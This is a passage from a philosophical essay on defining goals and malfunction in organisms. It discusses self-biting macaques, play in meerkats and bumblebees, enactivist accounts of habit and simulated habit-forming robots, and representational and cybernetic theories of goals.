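This requires a norm that a part can fail to meet while the animal is still alive, and Bich accepts that survival alone doesn't supply one. Saborido, Moreno and Mossio solve the problem by distinguishing basic functions, such as pumping blood, which keep the animal alive, from regulatory functions, which adjust the basic ones to circumstances. A part malfunctions when it still does its basic job but can't do what regulation requires of it. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, quotes their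 example of a coronary artery that carries enough blood for an animal at rest but can't widen when danger makes the heart pump faster.

Saborido and Moreno (2015), in *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective*, give four conditions for a malfunction:

1. **Dependence:** the rest of the organism relies on the part to do its job within a certain range.
2. **Failure:** in the present circumstances, the part can't work within that range.
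3. **Reaction:** the organism's regulatory system responds to the failure.
4. **Shortfall:** the response doesn't fully make up for it.

Saborido and Moreno say that, under the fourth condition, a narrowed heart valve malfunctions only when the rest of the body can no longer compensate for it. The valve between the heart and the aorta normally opens to 3 or 4 square centimetres, and it can narrow to a third of that before blood flow suffers. Beyond that point the heart wall thickens and pushes harder, which can keep the circulation normal for years.

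To apply the conditions to self-biting, we first need to identify a faulty part. The jaws work normally, so a better candidate is the system that releases cortisol, a stress hormone. When handlers catch self-injuring monkeys and take their blood, the monkeys' cortisol rises less than other monkeys' does. Yet their hair, which preserves a record of several months, contains more cortisol than usual. Novak and Meyer suggest that long-term stress has dampened the short-term response.

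Suppose a monkey's body relies on a strong release of cortisol in an emergency (dependence), and after months of stress it can no longer produce one (failure). The monkey becomes agitated and bites itself, which lowers its heart rate (reaction). The calm doesn't last, and the monkey bites itself again the next day (shortfall). All four conditions hold, but the biting is a reaction to the malfunction rather than the malfunction itself. The biting is for reducing arousal, just as the thickened heart wall is for pushing blood through a narrow valve, so this version of the malfunction theory is really the coping theory.

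A defender who wants to call the biting itself a malfunction could blame poor impulse control. *Neurocognitive dysfunction and pharmacological intervention using guanfacine in a rhesus macaque model* (Freeman, Rice and colleagues, 2015) used records of tests that 13 male macaques took years before their first recorded self-inflicted wounds. In one test, a monkey let go of a lever to touch a white key on a screen. Sometimes the key turned red after the monkey had let go, and the test measured how quickly it could stop. Monkeys that were slower to stop at two and a half years old tended to have worse wounds at seven, with a correlation of 0.56 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Mistakes at four and a half on a test of switching between rules predicted wounds better, with a correlation of 0.79.

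This is close to what the two-level account requires, which is a movement that works well but that its regulator can't stop in time. But all 13 monkeys had wounds, so the correlations concern how badly monkeys injure themselves, not why only some do. Poor control could also make a monkey that bites to calm itself bite harder than it needs to.

### Barandiaran's objection and the normative field

Barandiaran argues that the two-level account leaves out obvious malfunctions. A coronary artery that slowly deprives the heart of blood while a person is at rest should count as malfunctioning, even though no regulator has signalled it to widen. The account also has trouble with faulty regulators. A nervous system that fails to respond to danger is surely malfunctioning, but under this account it counts as such only if a higher regulator signals it to respond.

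The second objection matters for self-biting because the most likely faults are in the cortisol system and impulse control, which are both regulators. Saborido and Moreno define the norm for a part as whatever the regulatory system prescribes, which gives us no way to judge the regulatory system itself. Their account may therefore be unable to count either fault as a malfunction.

Barandiaran also finds the account needlessly complicated, since bodies mostly adjust gradually and don't switch between separate ways of operating. His alternative uses one map of the states an organism can be in. In the viable region, the organism will stay alive if conditions stay as they are. In the precarious region, it is alive but will die unless something changes. In the terminal region, no change can save it. For each state in the precarious region, the *normative field* gives the smallest steady change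 that would save the organism.

A simplified example shows how this works. An animal has R units of fat and burns d units a day more than it eats. If it raises its daily intake by m units each day, it will close the gap after d/m days, having used up d²/2m units of fat. To avoid starving it therefore needs

m > d²/2R

With 100 units of fat and a shortfall of 10 units a day, the animal has to increase its intake by more than 0.5 units each day. With only 20 units of fat, it has to increase it by more than 2.5. In Barandiaran's terms, the animal with 100 units could then do any of the following:

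| Daily change in intake | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | Functional | Right direction, fast enough |
| +0.3 | Subfunctional | Right direction, too slow |
| 0 | Nonfunctional | No effect when the animal needs one |
| −0.3 | Malfunctional | Wrong direction |

This allows for degrees of failure, and it applies to regulators as easily as to arteries. But for self-biting, the result depends on which quantity we put on the map. A monkey with a deep, infected wound needs the wound to close, and biting reopens it, so the biting is malfunctional. If months of high arousal also endanger the monkey, it needs its arousal to fall. Biting lowers it, so the same bite is functional, or subfunctional if the effect is too small. To get a single answer, we would have to combine the two quantities according to their effects on survival, which brings back the simple comparison of the monkey's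 chances with and without the behaviour.

For most self-biting, there may be no answer to whether it is a malfunction or a way of coping. If a monkey has only a few scrapes and its stress isn't dangerous, it is in the viable region, where the field doesn't require any change, so the biting isn't a dysfunction of any kind. We still don't know whether the monkey is trying to do something.

Barandiaran suggests finding the faulty part by working backwards and asking whether a realistic change to each part would be enough to fix the problem. With self-biting, the faulty part may be outside the monkey. If a companion is enough to stop the biting, the housing needed to change. The monkey's stress system might be working as well as any monkey's would after years alone in a cage.

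### How to tell coping from malfunction

One test is to calm a monkey by other means and see whether it stops biting itself. In *The efficacy of diazepam treatment for the management of acute wounding episodes* (2005), Tiefenbacher, Fahey and Rowlett gave eight monkeys the tranquillizer diazepam. The drug had no significant effect overall, but four of the monkeys bit themselves less. Novak and Meyer say that the other four got worse.

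Major, Kelly and colleagues injected a drug that causes anxiety into ten monkeys with a history of wounding themselves and six without one. Both groups scratched and yawned more, and their cortisol rose. Half of the self-injuring monkeys bit themselves more, but none of the other six did. The researchers conclude that anxiety triggers self-biting in some monkeys but not all.

These experiments can't show whether monkeys bite themselves in order to calm down. The biting might instead be a malfunction set off by stress, much as a cramp can be set off by tiredness and stop with rest. Both theories predict that a calmer monkey will bite itself less. To test between them, an experimenter has to leave the stress in place and change the effect of the biting.

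The drug naltrexone blocks the receptors for opioids, the body's own painkillers, which biting may release. If monkeys bite themselves for the opioids' effect, the drug should block that effect, and they should gradually stop biting. Novak and Meyer report that naltrexone reduced self-injury, and that the benefit was still present 110 to 200 days after treatment ended. This is the best evidence that monkeys bite themselves because of what they get from it. But self-injuring monkeys that had taken naltrexone also lacked certain brain abnormalities that researchers found in untreated ones, so the drug might have repaired a fault instead. And even if biting faded because it was no longer rewarded, it could have been a habit rather than the pursuit of a goal.

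A better experiment would give the monkey another way to calm down. Suppose pressing a lever opens a window onto a familiar companion, and seeing the companion lowers the monkey's heart rate as much as biting does. If the monkey bites itself to calm down, it should learn to press the lever when it becomes agitated, and return to biting if the lever stops working. If the biting is like a cramp, the monkey might still like the window, but it should keep biting whenever its agitation reaches the usual level, even on its way to the lever.

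The evidence from heart rate needs a similar check, because a heart rate that has just peaked will usually fall anyway. Suppose a monkey's heart rate rises to 180 beats a minute, the monkey bites itself, and a minute later the rate is 130. To tell whether the biting brought relief, we would need to compare this with times when the rate reached 180 and the monkey didn't bite. If the rate also fell to 130 within a minute at those times, the biting made no difference to it.

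The pattern of biting over time is just as ambiguous. *A Study of Spontaneous Self-Injurious Behavior and Neuroimaging in Rhesus Macaques* describes monkeys that sat quietly, bit themselves repeatedly in clusters, and then mostly became quiet again, and it suggests that they felt relief. But an epileptic seizure is also a burst of activity that ends in quiet, and people don't have seizures in order to feel calm, so the quiet after the biting doesn't show that the monkeys bit themselves for relief.

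One experiment doesn't fit the coping theory well. When researchers put self-injuring monkeys near an unfamiliar monkey, the self-injuring monkeys made more threats but didn't bite themselves more often. Meeting a stranger is presumably stressful, so monkeys that bite themselves to calm down should have had more reason to do it. The result also counts against the idea that caged monkeys bite themselves out of aggression they can't direct at others.

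Whether self-injury is a malfunction or a way of coping probably differs between monkeys. Novak and Meyer mention some that began to injure themselves because of arthritis, and a baboon that did it because staff kept responding with attention. The baboon's goal seems to have been to get that attention.

### When both explanations are true

Malfunction and coping can also occur together in one animal. A man with a broken ankle limps because his leg is injured, but he is still trying to get to the bathroom. Likewise, a fault in a monkey's stress system could leave it agitated for hours, and it could bite itself for relief. The philosopher Anya Plutynski argues, in a paper that *Four Ways of Going Right* discusses, that a mental illness can be functional in some respects and dysfunctional in others.

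This limits what we can learn from finding a fault in an animal. *DISC1 mutant macaques capture behavioral and neural hallmarks of psychiatric disease* describes monkeys with a mutation in a gene that researchers have linked to psychiatric illness. The monkeys injured themselves more than usual, though mostly by putting their teeth to their skin without breaking it. We know independently of the biting that something is wrong with them. But the mutation might cause the biting directly, or it might make the monkeys anxious, and they might bite themselves to cope.

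A defender of the survival definition could accept the coping theory and still claim a partial success, arguing that the monkey has a goal that generally serves survival but a bad way of reaching it. Calming down after a fright usually helps an animal survive, because it saves energy and lets the animal eat and sleep, and this would explain why monkeys seek calm at all. But for a monkey that wounds itself badly, pursuing calm in the only way it knows lowers its chance of survival, so its goal is still a bad one. The defender has to appeal again to what usually helps, and describing the goal as "calming down" rather than "calming down by biting" is as arbitrary as the earlier choice between "biting" and "biting oneself".

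### Could any behaviour refute the theory?

If a theory held that every goal serves survival, and that any behaviour that doesn't is a malfunction without a goal, no behaviour could count against it, because it would make no predictions about the apparent exceptions. The salmon's swim upriver could be called a malfunction of its navigation, smoking a malfunction of the reward system, and a hunger strike a malfunction of appetite.

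Organizational theorists can also avoid counterexamples by changing the system whose survival counts. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, uses panic disorder to argue against them. A panic attack makes a person watch anxiously for odd bodily sensations, which helps bring on the next attack. The person also avoids whatever seemed to cause the first attack, and so never learns that it was harmless. Because the parts of the disorder sustain one another in different ways, the organizational account seems to give them functions, although most doctors would call them dysfunctional. A theorist could reply that only contributions to the whole person's survival count. But organizational theorists counted parent and offspring as a single system to explain reproduction. If they can enlarge or shrink the system to suit the case, and call whatever still doesn't fit a malfunction, they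 can accommodate any behaviour.

Survival-based accounts are supposed to describe what biologists and the rest of us were already talking about when we said that an owl was trying to catch a mouse, so it matters whether they leave out the prisoner who is trying to win a concession. A defender might answer that definitions aren't supposed to be refutable, just as a square doesn't refute the definition of a triangle. That would be a fair answer if the defender were only proposing a new use for the word "goal".

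A defender's better answer is to use the word "malfunction" only when someone has identified the faulty part, shown that it is faulty without relying on the behaviour itself, and found that repairing it stops the behaviour. This rules out saying that a monkey bites itself because its impulse control is poor when the only evidence of poor impulse control is the biting. Freeman and colleagues come much closer to meeting this standard, because the monkeys' impulse control was tested years before the wounds appeared. They also found that guanfacine, a drug that acts on noradrenaline receptors, reduced the severity of wounds compared with a drug-free treatment, but they didn't show that it did so by improving the monkeys' self-control.

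Few claims of malfunction in psychiatry would meet the standard yet. According to a white paper written for the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual and quoted in Psychiatric Times, so little is known about how the brain performs basic mental functions that in most cases one can only "infer the probable presence of a biological dysfunction". The inference usually starts from the person's behaviour.

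Even a proven fault would not show that a behaviour has no goal. A scan might find a tumour in the hunger striker's brain that explains why the prisoner became so stubborn. The prisoner would still be refusing food to win a concession, and the governor would still be right to expect the strike to end once the authorities granted it. To show that the refusal had no goal, we would have to find that it continued whatever the authorities did, and we could find that out without asking whether it helped the prisoner survive.

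## Habits, play and neutral behaviour: patterns that maintain themselves

Much of what animals and people do seems to make no difference to how long they live. Otters juggle stones, kittens chase leaves, and people collect stamps or always take the same street to work. Any goals these activities have are neutral ones. If goals are defined by survival, these activities have none, even though a collector who spends ten years looking for one stamp is clearly trying to get it.

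A defender of the definition could reply that seemingly neutral behaviour has benefits biologists haven't found yet. Play is a good test of this reply, because biologists have spent decades looking for its benefits.

### Does play make a difference?

Biologists often identify play by five criteria from Gordon Burghardt. The behaviour brings no obvious immediate benefit, and the animal does it voluntarily or finds it rewarding. It differs in form from serious behaviour such as hunting. The animal repeats it, but not rigidly, and starts it when relaxed. Behaviour can meet these criteria whether or not it benefits the animal later. Adult meerkats, for example, fight over who breeds, so young ones that wrestle might be practising.

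Sharpe tested this idea on a wild population in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)* (2005). Play fighting did not make meerkats better at fighting later. Those that won the dominant breeding position in their group had played no more often or successfully than the littermates they defeated. Sharpe also found no evidence that play made playmates less aggressive towards each other or kept animals in their group for longer.

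On the blog Mainly Mongoose (2011), Sharpe argues that negative results like these are in a way more useful than positive ones. If the keenest players had become the best fighters, good health might have explained both. But a negative result can also mislead, because if weaker pups played more, practice could have improved their fighting without making them better than the others. Stopping some pups from playing could answer the question, but Sharpe explains in Natural History that nobody has prevented play, even in captive mammals, without disrupting the animals' lives so badly that any later change is impossible to interpret.

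Even a perfect experiment couldn't show that play has exactly no effect. Suppose 80 per cent of pups survive their first year without playing, and playing raises this to 81 per cent. A researcher would need about 25,000 pups in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

Meerkat play probably isn't neutral. Sharpe found that it uses energy, and that meerkats adjust how much they play to how much they eat. If play has no benefit, it presumably lowers their chances of survival slightly, which would make it a bad goal. Sharpe thinks play does have a benefit and suggests, partly because of research on rats, that it promotes the growth of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. For play to be strictly neutral, its harm and benefit would have to cancel out.

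Pigs provide slightly more evidence of a benefit. *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression* reports that pigs that had play-fought with many partners had fewer skin wounds after a later contest with one other pig. But they had no clear advantage after researchers mixed pigs into new groups, and other measures of a pig's place in the network of play fights predicted nothing. The one clear result could be due to chance because the study made so many comparisons.

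Bumblebees are a more surprising example. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) gave 45 bees a clear path from their nest to a supply of food. They put nine small, loose wooden balls on one side of the path and stuck nine more to the floor on the other. Over 18 days the bees climbed onto the loose balls and rolled them 910 times, and one bee did so 117 times. Before their first roll, the bees showed no clear preference for either side. Afterwards they entered the area with loose balls 1,467 times and the other area 952 times.

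The researchers found no practical use for the rolling. The bees never tried to feed from the balls or mate with them, and they weren't clearing the path, because they rolled the balls in all directions, even towards it. In another experiment, 42 bees reached their food through a chamber that was sometimes blue and sometimes yellow, and only one of the colours came with balls. The bees later chose between two empty chambers, one blue and one yellow. They preferred yellow overall, but were more likely to choose a colour if it had come with balls.

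Galpayage Dona and colleagues nevertheless suggest that ball rolling isn't goal-directed, because the bees didn't get faster at it with practice, whereas bees do get faster at handling flowers. This seems to follow only if the goal would be to move the ball efficiently. People who dance for pleasure don't finish dances sooner as they gain practice. The bees' choice of chamber is some evidence that they wanted the rolling itself, although a learned liking for a colour could produce the same choice.

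Rolling balls might also make young bees better at handling flowers, and young bees did roll the most. If so, skill with flowers would be the goal of rolling under a survival-based rule, just as exercise was the goal of a man's walk to the pub. Yet discovering this benefit wouldn't change what the bees were doing. Play is therefore a problem for the rule even if it helps survival, because its effect on survival doesn't show what the animal is after.

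### When the habit is what persists

Another repair comes from enactivism, which studies minds as self-maintaining patterns of bodily activity. It still derives goals from self-maintenance but changes what maintains itself. Enactivists started from the living body, much as organizational theorists did. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019), in *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, quote a description of survival as "the mother-value of all values". McGann, in *Enactive theorists do it on purpose*, objected that enactivism lacked an account of goals that covered social and cultural activities as well as biological maintenance.

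The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo and others have tried to fill this gap with habits. Often several ways of living are equally good for survival, and an animal sticks to one because it is used to it. Suppose a woman can walk to work along either of two streets. After a year of taking the same one, she takes it without thinking and is slightly annoyed when roadworks close it. Each walk strengthens the habit, and if she took the other street for a few months, the habit would fade. The habit therefore depends on its own effects, as a candle flame does. On the enactive view, this gives the habit its own norm, by which a walk that keeps the habit going is a success and the roadworks are a threat, though neither affects how long she will live.

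Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, simulated a robot whose habits form like a path across a lawn, where people walk on the worn grass and wear it down further. As the robot moved, its controller stored records of the state of its sensors and motors and how that state was changing. When the robot came back to a state similar to earlier ones, the records of those states steered it towards doing what it had done before, although the program gave it no reward for doing so.

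Each record has a weight w, which affects how strongly it steers the robot. The weight changes at the rate

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

where d is 1 when the robot is in exactly the recorded state and close to 0 when it is in a very different one. A record gains 9 units of weight for each unit of time that the robot spends in that state, and loses 1 for each unit that it spends far away. If the robot goes round a loop in 10 units of time and spends 1 of them at a particular record, the record gains 9 and loses 9, so its weight holds steady. If something stops the robot from going round the loop, the weight falls. A new record that the robot doesn't revisit for 1,000 units of time keeps only about 15 per cent of its original influence.

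Egbert and Barandiaran made a simple robot roll back and forth on one side of a lamp for 20 units of time, then let its records of that movement control it. The robot kept moving in much the same way. When they moved it back to its starting point, it soon returned to the same movement at the same distance from the lamp. In another experiment, they gave a robot random records and no training. It settled into several routines, one of which took it round the lamp in a square with rounded corners. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* describes a later simulation in which a robot left one of its patterns and briefly returned to it three times.

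Survival can't explain why these robots kept repeating their behaviour, because they had no fuel to run out of and couldn't die. Reward can't explain it either. In the learning rule for smoking, the value V rises only if cigarettes are rewarding, whereas here repetition is enough. This makes the simulation a good model of habits that seem to have no point, such as always sitting in the same chair. It is weaker evidence that the robots were trying to do anything, since a marble also returns to the bottom of its bowl without trying to. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether a single habit is enough for agency.

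A habit can also keep going without the person wanting it to. Suppose a smoker could take a pill that made tonight's cigarette the last one they would ever crave. Many smokers would take the pill and still go out for the cigarette, because they want the nicotine without wanting the habit to persist.

### Goals as temporary attractors

Barandiaran and Rama put less weight on single habits. They write that a habit on its own is more like a parasite than a subject. An animal or person has a behavioural identity to maintain only when many habits depend on one another, and the network of action patterns then persists as a whole. For example, the stamp collector's walk to work leads to the habits of the office, and the wages from that work pay for the stamps.

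Within this network, a goal is a temporary attractor. An ordinary attractor does not allow for failure, and it lasts, whereas people stop pursuing a goal once they have reached it. Barandiaran and Rama compare behaviour to a ball rolling on an elastic blanket. The ball rolls towards low places but stretches the blanket as it moves, which changes where it rolls next. Reaching a goal similarly changes what attracts the agent, so it moves on to something else.

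Their main example is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. The fridge and pantry have no ginger ale, and the nearby shop doesn't have the right brand, so the guest gets it from a café and then finds the glass by the kitchen sink. The guest needs both the ginger ale and the glass, but could get the ginger ale in any of several places. Each goal is a means to a higher one. The guest looks for the glass in order to have the drink, and the drink helps the guest feel at ease with other people. The highest goal is the self-maintenance of the guest's whole network of habits.

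Barandiaran and Rama then set conditions for how a goal-directed action starts, continues and ends. The action has to start because of the goal. If you come across a 50-euro note in the street, you bend down in order to pick it up, but you hadn't walked there in order to find it. During the action, you have to be able to correct for disturbances and try another method if something blocks the first. The ending also has to depend on the goal. If you succeed, you turn to something else, and if you fail, you try again, change your method or give up. Giving up leaves some trace, such as frustration or relief, that affects what you do next.

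The condition on endings rules out blind repetition as the pursuit of a goal. Someone who compulsively keeps checking a locked door without learning anything new isn't pursuing a goal by checking, and neither is a soldier in shock who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty gun. We could apply this condition to self-biting without asking whether it helps the monkey survive. If a monkey kept biting itself long after it had calmed down, that would count against calm as the goal of the biting.

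A habit can also get in the way of a goal. In a classic experiment on babies aged 8 to 12 months, an adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama say that the baby is trying to get the toy but that the practised movement towards A interferes with this goal. Babies look more at the people around them just after the mistake, which suggests that they expected to find the toy.

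Barandiaran and Rama add that the habit has a goal too, which is to repeat itself. This is hard to reconcile with their own conditions. No single reach could complete that goal so that another could replace it. If the adult took A away, we wouldn't expect the baby to look for another way to reach for A, though it might look for another way to get the toy.

Some neutral behaviour fits the conditions easily. A person sits down to finish a jigsaw, tries another piece when one doesn't fit, and stops when the picture is complete. The bees fit the conditions less well, because they rolled a ball for anything from half a second to half a minute and nothing obvious marked the end as a success. Barandiaran and Rama allow for norms, such as norms of style, that govern how something is done without requiring any particular result. Play and dancing may belong there, although such a norm would still have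 to explain why a bee goes back to the balls.

This theory explains goal-directed action mostly by the conditions for starting, continuing and ending an action, which don't mention self-maintenance. Self-maintenance comes in only at the top level, where the original problem returns. Suppose a woman decides to become a nun. She sells her flat, leaves her job, says goodbye to her friends, and deals with each obstacle as it comes up. She obviously has a goal, but reaching it will destroy most of the habits she had when she set out. Entering the convent is a bad goal for her old way of life, as spawning is for a salmon. A defender could reply that the old and new networks of habits are stages of one longer-lived network, as Saborido and colleagues said of parents and offspring. But then it is unclear what change a network could fail to survive, and so what its self-maintenance rules out.

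### Is every habit good by its own standard?

If a pattern is good because it maintains itself, then each cigarette is good by the standard of smoking, and it is hard to see how any habit could be bad. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese raise this objection and reply that it works only if we judge habits one at a time. They define a bad habit as one that keeps itself going but harms a person's well-being, because it consistently overrides other actions and habits that suit the situation. Well-being here depends on how well the person's habits fit together.

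They illustrate this with Alice, a professional cellist who also climbs mountains, campaigns for veganism, has a family and goes to clubs with friends. If she hurts her hand on a climb, she can't rehearse, but that alone doesn't make climbing a bad habit. It would become one if she regularly climbed when she should have been doing something else. Similarly, playing video games becomes a bad habit when it keeps interfering with homework, housework and friends.

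A bad habit in this sense need not be a bad goal. A student who misses every deadline because of video games has a bad habit, even if the games don't shorten his life. A woman in a wine-tasting club may drink in a way that fits in well with her friendships and other pleasures but could slowly ruin her health. Her drinking seems to be a bad goal but not a bad habit, at least until illness stops her from doing other things that matter to her. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese call cases like hers a grey area because that may eventually happen.

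Habits that harm the body may tend to break down by themselves if the agent can sense the harm, which would help a defender of defining goals by survival. In a model by Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese, a simulated agent could sense its own blood sugar. In several runs, the only habits that lasted kept its blood sugar within safe limits, because a routine can last only if what the agent senses is fairly predictable. But smoking can do harm for decades before the smoker feels much of it, so the habit has plenty of time to become stable. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese say that modelling unhealthy habits still needs further work.

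### A life organised around a drug

Judging a habit by what it overrules works only if the person has other habits. Imagine a man who has used heroin for twenty years. He once had ten other regular activities, and the drug made him miss six of them in a typical week. He gave up those six, and later the other four. Now he sells heroin to pay for his own supply, all his friends use it, and they meet at his flat. He has no job, hobby or family left to neglect. The number of activities that the drug overrules has fallen from six to zero, but his life has got worse.

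Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese recognise that addiction can take over a person's whole identity. A nightclub where someone used to dance and meet people becomes just a place to buy drugs. They could therefore take into account the activities that person used to care about when judging the addiction. That seems right in this case, but it wouldn't help with someone who grew up among heroin users and never had a different life.

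They also describe well-being as being able to respond to a rich and varied range of possibilities. The heroin user's range is very narrow, but so is that of a pianist who practises ten hours a day. A narrow network can maintain itself as well as a varied one, so self-maintenance doesn't explain why variety would be good. Enactivists would need a further premise about value, just as Holt argued that McLaughlin needed one for survival.

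Another suggestion is that addiction causes tension because the person is frustrated that they can't develop other sides of themselves. If the man feels this way, he still has wishes that his addiction overrides, so the network reply works for him, though not for a user who is content. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese add that an extreme habit can eventually threaten a person's life. Appealing to this danger brings back the survival standard, and the danger doesn't apply to every user. Someone with a clean and steady supply might avoid most of it, and the monkeys that Deneau and colleagues allowed to take morphine generally stayed healthy.

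None of this affects whether the man has a goal. If the police arrest his supplier, he will look for another one, whether his habit is bad, good or somewhere in between. The network may help us decide whether he should want heroin, but we can tell that he is trying to get it without considering the network.

### Garson's objection applied to habits

Garson argues that organizational accounts grant functions too freely. His example, panic disorder, is an even harder problem for a theory that starts from habits. Enactivists can't reply that only the whole person's survival counts, because they have given habits norms of their own. They also can't dismiss panic disorder as a single parasitic habit, because it can involve several habits, such as checking one's pulse, avoiding supermarkets and always sitting near the door. These habits can support one another by maintaining the fear, and by the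 norms of that network, shopping without fear is a failure.

On Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese's account, a habit can be bad for a person and still have its own norm. They could say that the network is bad for the person because it takes priority over shopping, travelling and seeing friends, and this is surely true. But if a habit's function is whatever it contributes to the network, then the function of checking one's pulse is to keep the panic disorder going.

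The person who checks their pulse would give a different answer. They want to know whether they are about to have a heart attack, and they stop once their pulse seems normal. Garson's own theory comes closer to this answer, though it still gives a function to part of a disorder. If checking won out over other responses to fear because it brought relief, then its function is to bring relief. If a doctor explains that checking helps to bring on the next panic attack, the person has a reason to stop, which would make no sense if the point of checking were to bring on attacks.

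## Definitions of a goal that leave survival out

We can understand why someone with panic disorder checks their pulse without asking whether the checking sustains the person, a lineage or a network of habits. Perhaps a definition of goals doesn't need to mention survival or any other kind of self-maintenance. Leaving these out makes bad goals much easier to explain. But the definition then needs another way to explain why a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl isn't trying to get there, since it can no longer appeal to survival.

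### Two kinds of goal

The philosophers Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini keep survival as a goal but add others. On their theory, a part of an organism has a function if parts of that type regularly contribute to the organism's goals. *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, a summary of one of their papers, gives survival and inclusive fitness as the standard goals and adds that organisms may have more. (An animal's inclusive fitness depends on the young it has and the young it helps its relatives have.) *Functional Mechanisms*, a later chapter by Piccinini, divides goals into biological ones, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping, and nonbiological ones, which are "any other goals pursued by organisms".

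This scheme covers all the awkward cases with goals that don't have to lengthen the organism's life. A spawning salmon is reproducing. An alga that kills itself is helping others, which according to *Rethinking Biological Functions* can be relatives, unrelated organisms or even other species. The smoker, the hunger striker and the stamp collector have nonbiological goals.

The theory explains biological goals better than nonbiological ones. *Rethinking Biological Functions* says that the goals on the biological list are those that populations must pursue to continue existing. The theory therefore still relies on persistence, but of a population. This reason may not cover the whole list, since a species could probably last without ever helping another species, but we can use it to argue about what belongs there. The theory gives no similar reason for counting nicotine as a goal. Nicotine is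 a goal if an organism pursues it, and the theory doesn't define pursuing. Before we could classify calm as a nonbiological goal of a monkey that bites itself, we would have to establish that the monkey was pursuing calm.

So the theory assumes the second kind of goal. This is reasonable for a theory of functions, which has to take something as given. Older versions, such as Christopher Boorse's, relied on an account of goal-directed systems, roughly those that adjust their behaviour to reach the same result. *Rethinking Biological Functions* drops this account because a system can apparently be goal-directed without its parts having functions, and vice versa. That may be right about functions, but it removes the theory's only explanation of what pursuing a goal is. Organisms spend energy and resources on pursuing their goals, but this isn't enough to identify a goal, since a body also spends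 energy on growing a tumour.

The gap matters when goals of different kinds conflict. *Teleological Functions* describes a problem the philosopher Elselijn Kingma found in the earlier theory. A stomach full of food might stop digesting because its owner is running hard or has swallowed poison. In both cases it contributes nothing to the owner's goals for the moment, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. Piccinini answers that the runner's muscles need the blood more urgently, so the idle stomach is part of a trade-off.

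A diver may hold her breath for six minutes to set a record. Her lungs aren't taking in oxygen, but nobody would say they are malfunctioning. Calling this a trade-off means saying that the record is more urgent than oxygen, which is false if urgency is measured by survival. If it is measured by what the diver wants, we need to know what makes something a thing she wants.

### Goals that an animal represents

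One answer is that the diver has the record in mind. Okasha describes a debate in which animal behaviour researchers use "goal-directed" in roughly this sense, calling behaviour goal-directed only if it comes from inner states that resemble beliefs and desires. An insect that flies towards a lamp doesn't qualify, but a rat that finds its way out of a complicated maze might.

This view allows for bad goals, because what an animal represents doesn't have to be good for it, or even exist. Okasha mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up. If the salmon has some representation of the stream, it can be trying to get there even though the stream no longer exists.

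The hard part is finding out what an animal represents. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that only creatures with language can have beliefs, while the biologist Anthony Trewavas argues that plants are literally intelligent. Most researchers take a position in between. Carolyn Ristau studied piping plovers, which pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near their young. The birds adjust the display so closely to the predator's position and movements that Ristau thinks they must want to lead it away.

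A simple rule can produce behavior that looks planned. *Portia* spiders hunt by making long detours around obstacles, during which they lose sight of their prey, and they seem to study the route before they set off. Experiments showed that they choose a direction at each moment based on whether they can see horizontal lines, rather than planning the route.

One of the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's two criteria for telling goal-directed actions from habits is that the action must depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome. Researchers test this with outcome devaluation, in which they make a food unappealing to rats and then see whether the rats still press the lever that used to deliver it.

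The experimenter removes the lever before giving the rats food pellets and then an injection that makes them ill, so that they don't connect the lever itself with illness. The lever delivers nothing during the test, so that the rats can't learn then that pressing it brings something they now dislike. A comparison group gets the same pellets and the same injection on separate days, which shows whether illness alone makes rats less active. With these precautions, a rat that presses less has probably combined its knowledge that pressing the lever brings pellets with its new dislike of them. Recently trained rats usually pass this test, and rats with long training usually fail it.

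Dickinson's other criterion is that the animal must be sensitive to whether its action causes the reward. If food stops depending on the lever and starts depending on a chain, the rat should learn to pull the chain. Okasha thinks this is too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to work out what would happen if it acted differently. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria.

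Neither criterion depends on what is good for the animal. A monkey that presses a lever for codeine until it dies could meet both. Self-biting is harder to test this way, because calming a monkey beforehand also removes the agitation that sets off the biting.

Defining goals by representation gives up much of what made survival attractive as a definition, because it excludes tadpoles and kidneys, which don't have beliefs or desires. The ethologist David McFarland didn't believe in mental representations, so he denied that even people have goals in this sense, good or bad.

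Okasha suggests a broader version, in which representations needn't be conscious or belong to the whole animal. A system might have an inner state that stands for the goal, compare it with the system's present state, and change the present state to match. But it is hard to keep this version from being too broad. Tugby discusses the philosopher Fred Adams's proposal that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the temperature the thermostat aims at. He replies that a dial can't literally represent anything unless it is about something, as a thought is, and that we may not be able to explain what "about" means without mentioning purposes.

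This reply also has trouble with bad goals. Suppose a brain state is about nicotine because of what the state is for, and what it is for depends on how it helps the smoker survive. The smoker would then, once again, not count as having a goal. Learning could instead explain what the state is for, as it does in Dretske's theory, but then learning gives the smoker a goal, and the representation is only the form the goal takes.

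### Goals in behaviour alone

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to explain purpose without mentioning minds. Their model was the homing missile, which turns when its target turns. Such machines use negative feedback, in which part of a machine's output returns as input and limits further output. A thermostat, for example, switches off the heating once the room is warm. The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later put more weight on perseverance and on plasticity, which is the ability to reach the same end by different routes.

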